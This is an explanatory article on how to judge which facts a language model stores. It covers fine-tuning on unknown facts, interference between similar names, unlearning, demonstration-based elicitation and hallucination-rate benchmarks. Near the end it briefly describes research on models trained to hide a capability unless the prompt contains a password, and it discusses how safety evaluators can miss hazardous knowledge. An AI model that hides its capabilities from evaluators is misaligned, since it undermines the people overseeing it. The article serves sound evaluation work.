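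accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

If half of the training facts are known, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only those, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. Accuracy followed a similar but weaker pattern on relations absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

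Training worked best with facts the model already answered correctly some of the time. These led to 43.6% accuracy at the early stopping point, compared with 40.5% for facts it always answered correctly. This may be because they gave the model practice in recalling less certain facts.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the later decline, but the model got fewer questions right at the early stopping point. It answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36.3% of all questions, compared with 43.0% when trained on the original answers. The replacements presumably led the model to answer "I don't know" to some questions it could have answered correctly.

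Yuan and colleagues found a similar difference in a smaller experiment with LLaMA-7B. Exact match was 33.00% after training on 2,500 known facts, 27.55% after training on 2,500 unknown facts and 29.30% after training on a mixture. In a separate test, exact match was 10.75% after training on false answers and 28.75% after training on true answers to the same questions, although false demonstrations in a prompt had barely affected this model.

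### Interference between similar names

The effect also occurs in newer models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the training data contained only known facts.

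Training on unknown facts may make known facts harder to recall because it teaches a model to guess, or because the new facts take up limited storage space. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

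Training on 10,000 new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points when the facts used city-like names and by 2.1 points when they used identifiers. After a million new facts, the drops were 39 points with city-like names and at most 4 with identifiers. Neither guessing nor the number of facts explains the difference, because both were the same in the two sets.

Kaplan and colleagues propose that facts about similar names interfere with each other. They describe memory as a sum of associations, each linking the hidden state for a subject to an answer. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of Greece also changes for Milan:

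change in Greece's score for Milan = strength of the update towards Greece × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

The similarity here is between the two names' hidden states. City-like names resembled real cities more than identifiers did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 versus 0.45. If enough such changes add up, Greece overtakes Italy as the answer for Milan. Milan's association with Italy is still part of the sum, so in this model a wrong answer does not mean that training erased the fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss in real models may also be a recall problem.

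Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of itself reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. A related method recovered about a third of the drop on TriviaQA that Chen and colleagues had found after medical training.

### How far prompts close the gap

If training on unknown facts mainly makes older facts harder to recall, a better prompt should reduce the damage. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B on known and unknown facts. They then tested both copies with demonstrations drawn from the known training facts, with or without step-by-step reasoning. These are exact-match scores for the base models after full training, first with the plain question and then with the improved prompt:

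| Model and questions | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on known facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, EntityQuestions | 24.80% → 38.95% | 38.50% → 42.20% | 13.70 → 3.25 |
| Llama, PopQA | 26.98% → 37.89% | 35.55% → 38.66% | 8.57 → 0.77 |
| Llama, MMLU | 33.90% → 54.60% | 37.10% → 67.86% | 3.20 → 13.26 |
| Mistral, EntityQuestions | 18.00% → 32.95% | 34.45% → 37.95% | 16.45 → 5.00 |
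| Mistral, PopQA | 20.54% → 35.76% | 31.67% → 35.90% | 11.13 → 0.14 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 26.52% → 55.13% | 34.81% → 58.39% | 8.29 → 3.26 |

On EntityQuestions and PopQA, which ask about single facts, the improved prompts closed about 70–99% of the gap. The models had already been trained to give short answers, so correcting the format probably explains little of this improvement. Llama's gap on MMLU widened, perhaps because MMLU's exam questions vary more in format and often require reasoning.

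These figures may somewhat overstate how well the prompts work, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. They also compared two trained copies with each other, which does not show whether either recalled as much as the original model. Simply rewording the questions lowered accuracy and left a large gap on EntityQuestions.

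Gong and colleagues explain the results by treating a model's knowledge of a relation as a graph. Some edges connect a subject to the answer the model gives when asked about it, and others connect similar names. Training on a known fact tends to add edges for similar subjects too. An unknown fact often concerns a subject with few close neighbours, so training on it adds fewer edges. Demonstrations temporarily add the same kind of edges as training, and they help more when more edges are missing.

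The proof of the effect covers a simplified one-layer transformer and assumes, among other things, that facts are evenly distributed. The graph fits the main results, but so does a simpler explanation: training on unknown facts teaches the model to guess, and demonstrations with known answers lead it to use its stored facts again. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

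### Unlearning: removal or suppression

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as private or dangerous information, whereas the loss of recall in the earlier cases was a side effect. One common method reverses normal training on the text to be forgotten, which makes that text less probable, and trains the model normally on other text to preserve its abilities. The model may then stop giving an answer even though information about it remains in the weights.

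Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so, complete removal would produce the same weights, apart from random variation. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer must be zero:

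I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

Nobody can check directly whether unlearning has removed facts from a large model, so Deeb and Roger used facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. After unlearning, they retrained the model on some of these facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on some of them could not have restored the rest.

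With all three unlearning methods, accuracy on facts learned in pretraining returned to at least 88% of the original model's level, provided that unlearning had largely preserved the model's other abilities. Most of the information was therefore still in the model. But a figure of 88% overstates the share of facts that remained, because the test was multiple-choice. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, which is already 31% of an original score of 80%.

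They also tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model in a separate round of training. Their results suggest that testing an unlearning method on such newly taught facts can overstate how thoroughly it works on facts from pretraining.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the prompt brought back some supposedly unlearned knowledge. Because the weights stayed the same, this is more direct evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, unless the prompt helped the model guess. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), places most methods based on reversed training at the lowest of its three levels of unlearning, where a model no longer gives the answer under standard prompts but may still store it.

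Shah, Hu and Le (2025) conclude in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* that unlearning changes a model's underlying knowledge as well as its answers. They studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. Before unlearning, the models more often recalled facts with many connections to their other knowledge, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning, this relationship reversed. The removal may still be incomplete, since a method can weaken a fact without erasing it.

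Removal is harder to show than suppression, because another test may recover a fact that the first one missed. A stronger case for removal requires several different tests, including retraining, that recover the fact before unlearning but fail to recover it afterwards.

A model may still give the right answer after a fact has been completely removed. For example, a model that no longer stores Marta Wellin's birthplace can infer it if it retains the facts that she was born in the same city as her brother and that he was born in Trieste. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that tests often overestimate unlearning when they ignore such related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, "deep unlearning", which also requires that the model be unable to infer the fact from what it retains.

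## Judging what a deployed model knows

A tester of a deployed chatbot usually sees only its answers, not its hidden states or training data. How much an answer reveals about stored facts depends on the prompt and on how easy the answer is to guess:

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a bare question | The model can recall the fact | The model guessed or inferred the answer |
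| Right answer only with demonstrations | The bare question was part of the problem | The demonstrations made a guess easier |
| Wrong answer under one prompt | The model does not reliably recall the fact under this prompt | The model stores the fact |
| "I don't know" | The model declines under this prompt | The model stores the fact and could state it |
| Wrong answer under every prompt tried | The model is less likely to store the fact | All the prompts share a weakness |

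Ten sets of demonstrations will not help, for example, if the question after them always has a wording that the model handles badly.

### Grading facts with many sets of demonstrations

For their 2024 study of training on unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues had to establish what the PaLM 2-S base model already knew. They drew ten random sets of four demonstrations for each relation, so that, for example, a question about someone's occupation came after four solved questions about other people's occupations.

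After each set, the model answered once by greedy decoding and 16 times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, which they scored by exact match and used to sort the facts into four grades:

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all 10 right | any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | 1 to 9 right | any result | 25% |
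| Weakly known | none right | at least 1 right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 34% |

The shares cover 81,700 questions about 12 relations. The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, so that fact was highly known. Its greedy answer for the capital of Toledo District, Belize, was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. Its greedy answers never gave Scott McGrew's occupation as journalist, but some of its sampled answers did, so that fact was weakly known.

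The grades varied widely between relations. About 61% of the capitals were highly known and 8% unknown, while 5% of the birthplaces were highly known and 53% unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues checked the lowest grade, "unknown", by testing the model again after further training on other questions. In their main comparison, it correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions graded unknown. This figure was higher when they used fewer than ten sets of demonstrations to assign the grades, so using fewer sets had led them to grade more recallable facts as unknown.

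The check shows that these facts are hard to recall, but not that they are missing from the weights. All ten prompts for a relation used the same question template, and another wording might have worked better.

Some facts are also graded "unknown" partly because of how the question was worded or how the answer was scored. One question was "Where is Benedict located?", and the only accepted answer was Hubbard County, although several US states have a place called Benedict. In a sample of 100 answers that exact match had rejected, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference.

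The method also takes a lot of computation. Each question took 170 runs of the model, and grading the whole dataset took more than 15 million. Researchers still use it. Kaplan and colleagues applied the same four grades in 2026 and reserved a group of highly known facts to measure forgetting.

### How one set of demonstrations can miss a fact

Suppose a model recalls a fact by greedy decoding after 7 of 10 sets of demonstrations. A tester who picks one of these sets at random has a 3/10, or 30%, chance of picking one that fails and recording the fact as unknown. With three different sets, the chance that all of them fail is much smaller:

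3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 0.8%

If a model recalls each of 1,000 facts after about 70% of demonstration sets, a test that uses a randomly chosen set for each fact will give a score close to 70%. That score is a good estimate of the model's average recall, but the list of about 300 missed facts is misleading, because the model recalls each of them after most sets. If the tester uses the same set for all 1,000 questions, the score may also be a poor estimate of average recall, because one unhelpful set can lower it.

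A quarter of the facts tested on PaLM 2-S were graded "maybe known." If a tester uses greedy decoding and only one set of demonstrations, whether the model gets one of these facts right depends on which set the tester chose.

Ten sets still give only a rough estimate for a single fact. If the sets are a random sample of all possible sets, 7 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval). A fact that the model recalls after 90% of possible sets has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being recalled after all ten and graded highly known, so the top grade does not guarantee recall after another set.

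### How many prompts can make a guess look like knowledge

Trying more prompts reduces the risk of missing a stored fact but gives the model more chances to guess. Suppose a model has not stored someone's birthplace and picks at random from 100 equally likely cities. The chance that 50 independent guesses include the right city is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A tester who counts any correct answer as knowledge would wrongly credit the model with about 39 of every 100 facts it was only guessing. With 170 independent guesses, as many answers as Gekhman and colleagues collected per question, the chance of at least one correct guess rises to 82%. Real answers vary less than independent guesses, because a model tends to repeat the same guess, especially at low temperatures. Even so, a single right answer among 160 samples is weak evidence of a stored fact, and the weakly known grade probably includes some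 lucky guesses.

One remedy is to require several successes. In the example with 50 guesses, the chance of at least three right answers is 1.4%. But this does not help when the model repeats the same guess. A model that answers "Vienna" for every composer will be right about each composer born in Vienna with every set of demonstrations.

A tester can detect such guesses by comparing the model's answer for each person with the birthplace of a different person of similar nationality and profession. If the answers match that other person's birthplace nearly as often as the correct one, the score comes mostly from guessing.

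Choosing the best-scoring prompt can also inflate the overall score. Suppose 50 prompts are equally good, and with any of them the model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The average score will be about 50%, but if the results are independent, the best of the 50 prompts will score about 61% by luck. A tester should therefore choose the prompt on one group of questions and report its score on another.

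Testing the chosen prompt on held-out questions corrects the estimate of how well it works. This does not show whether the model guessed a particular right answer, so the tester still needs the comparison with other people's birthplaces.

### How current factual tests prompt models

Current tests of factual knowledge mostly ask each question once, without demonstrations. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced one widely used set, SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates and questions with doubtful answers.

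Haas and colleagues ran each model with its standard settings and without search or other tools. They don't mention giving the models demonstrations or telling them to decline when unsure. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model lists several candidates without choosing one, its answer counts as not attempted. Many numerical questions have a range of accepted answers. For example, 103 km now counts as correct for the length of a cycle race whose reference answer is 105 km.

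AA-Omniscience, by contrast, encourages models to decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built it from 6,000 questions on law, health, software and other professional subjects. The prompt asks for just the answer and tells the model to be clear if it does not know, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer" (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

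The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis runs this test once per model, without tools and "without examples or demonstrations". It uses a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models and usually 0.6 for reasoning models. The published results list the same model separately at different reasoning levels.

The Parametric test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so the facts were probably in the models' training data. A wrong answer on this test is therefore more likely to be a recall failure than a wrong answer on a test of facts from obscure sources, but a fact's presence in Wikipedia does not prove that a particular model stored it.

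All three tests are weighted towards questions that models find difficult, so a score of 55% does not mean that a model knows 55% of the facts people ask about. The way questions were selected can also affect how models rank. When several questions in SimpleQA were similar, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This may be why three models scored significantly lower on the reduced set than on the original: GPT-4o and two successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

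### Scores when a model may decline

Some results for *SimpleQA Verified* from 2025 show how much a model's willingness to answer affects its score:

| Model | Right, all questions | Attempted | Right, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 97.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% |

Claude Opus 4 answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o, but it declined almost two thirds of them. The table doesn't show how many of those it would have got right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted is not a fair estimate for the rest, because it presumably declined the harder ones. Its score would have been about 26% if it had answered 10% of the declined questions correctly, and about 39%, higher than GPT-4o's, if it had answered 30% of them correctly.

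A low score on a test where the model may decline to answer is therefore poor evidence that it stores few facts. Tao and colleagues had already found that, when given an "unsure" option, a model can choose it even for questions it could answer correctly.

### What a hallucination rate measures

People often call a model's confident false statements hallucinations. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

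hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

They also report a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, and Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The remaining figures follow from the definitions (rounded):

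| Model and reasoning level | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has by far the higher hallucination rate, at 69%, but it also gives more right answers. About 22% of its answers are wrong, not 69%. The rate is high because the model rarely declines when it cannot give the right answer.

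The rate can also change a lot while accuracy barely changes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 54%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 46% to about 23% of all questions. Most of that drop would have come from declining more often or giving more partial answers, not from recalling more facts.

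None of these figures separates recall failures from encoding failures. Suppose a model stores 80 of the 100 facts in a test and recalls 60 of them. Its hallucination rate is 100% if it guesses wrongly on the other 40 questions and 0% if it declines them all, although it stores the same 80 facts in both cases. The rate is useful for deciding how far to trust an answer, but it is almost no help in judging which facts the model stores.

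Different tests also use the same name for very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then 2% later that day. Comparing OpenAI's figures with the 51% from Artificial Analysis requires knowing which questions each test used and what each rate was a percentage of.

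### Predicting what users will see

To estimate how often users will get a right answer, a tester should reproduce the conditions of use, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), reasoning setting and temperature, and with questions worded as users word them. The test should leave out demonstrations because most users do not supply them. Including them could raise the score by correcting recall failures that users would encounter.

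The test should also give the model the same tools it has when deployed. Haas and colleagues found that models scored almost perfectly on their test when given tools such as search. A closed-book score is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot with search answers such questions correctly, though it is relevant when the chatbot answers without searching.

A single run is enough to estimate a model's average score but not to list the facts it knows, because sampling can give different answers to the same question. Jackson and colleagues ran their 6,000 questions ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall score hardly varied, although individual answers may have changed.

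Wrong answers count in full here, even if the model stores the fact, because they misinform the user either way.

### Estimating what the weights hold

A tester who wants to know what a model stores should vary everything that can block recall, including the demonstrations, the wording of the question and the amount of reasoning. The prompt should discourage the model from declining to answer, and the scoring should accept correct answers in an unexpected form. Demonstrations that correctly answer questions the model could answer itself are a reasonable default, because demonstrations with false answers about facts it knows can lower scores sharply.

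For each fact, the tester can then report the share of prompts that led to a right answer, which is more informative than a single label. A fact recalled with 45 of 50 sets of demonstrations is very probably stored, while one recalled with only one set may be a guess.

Excluding any guesses it includes, the total is still a lower bound on the number of facts the model has stored. A tester who has the source text can add a completion test, and one with access to the hidden states can add a probe. Either may find facts that no set of demonstrations brings out.

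### Ruling out hazardous knowledge

Safety evaluators may need to know, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a common way to assess capabilities quickly, which is to prompt a model with hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Right answers that are too specific to guess can reveal dangerous knowledge, but wrong answers are much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

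The probability that a model stores a fact after it has failed to state it depends on two numbers. One is the tester's initial estimate *s* that the fact is stored, and the other is the chance *m* that the test would miss it if it were:

P(stored | failed) = s × m / (s × m + 1 − s)

Suppose the tester starts with a 50% probability that the model has stored a fact (s = 0.5), and the test would miss a stored fact 30% of the time. Assuming that a model without the fact always fails, one failure lowers the probability to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%.

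Testing with more sets of demonstrations can further reduce the probability that the model stores the fact, but only if the sets fail for different reasons. If 20% of stored facts can't be recalled with any of the tester's prompts, the probability cannot fall below 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%, however many prompts fail. A refusal provides even less evidence. A model trained to decline every question about a subject will decline whether or not it stores the answer, so the probability stays at 50%.

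Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". The institute says good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model. It mentions carefully written prompts and access to external tools among the many ways to improve performance after training.

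The abstract of *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release. A user may likewise find a prompt that makes a deployed model recall a fact the evaluators missed.

The same study evaluates elicitation methods on models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the capability is there, they can see how often a method misses it. A tester could use such models to estimate *m*, although a capability hidden by training may be easier or harder to bring out than a fact the model fails to recall.

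To reduce *m*, an evaluator can, besides giving demonstrations, supply the start of an answer, test a version of the model that was not trained to refuse, or retrain the model on related facts, as in the tests of unlearning. The last two usually require the developer's cooperation. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can show that a model has hazardous knowledge but is much less likely to be able to show that it does not.

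Strong elicitation can also put knowledge into the prompt. If an expert writes demonstrations that explain most of a dangerous procedure, the model may infer the missing step without having stored it. Giving the same prompts to a model trained without text on the subject would help to distinguish inference from recall. An inferred step may still matter for safety, but it would not show that the model's weights hold the fact.

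### What to report

A tester who tries many prompts and reports only the best one makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them. Testers of factual recall could register the number of demonstration sets and the rule for choosing between prompts before anyone sees the results.

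This is how a tester might report an invented test of 1,000 birthplaces:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Four true ones per set, drawn at random from 500 other birthplaces; full text attached |
| Number of sets | 10, all fixed in advance |
| Order | Two random orders of each set, making 20 prompts |
| Settings | Greedy decoding, reasoning off, no search, no invitation to decline |
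| Scoring rule | A second model judges whether the answer names the right city; declined answers counted separately |
| Average recall | 62% |
| Spread between prompts | 55% to 67% |
| Spread between facts | 41% recalled under all 20 prompts, 78% under at least one |
| Guessing check | 3% of answers match the birthplace of a similar person |

Readers can use the text of the demonstrations to check whether any contains an answer to a test question. Testing each set in two orders allows a rough comparison between the effects of reordering demonstrations and replacing them.

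Both the spread in average recall across prompts and the variation in recall of individual facts are necessary. For 37% of the facts, whether the model recalls them depends on which of the 20 prompts it is given, and a test with only one of these prompts would have recorded each of those facts as simply known or unknown. The averages alone could suggest that the choice of prompt matters little, because they differ by at most 12 points.
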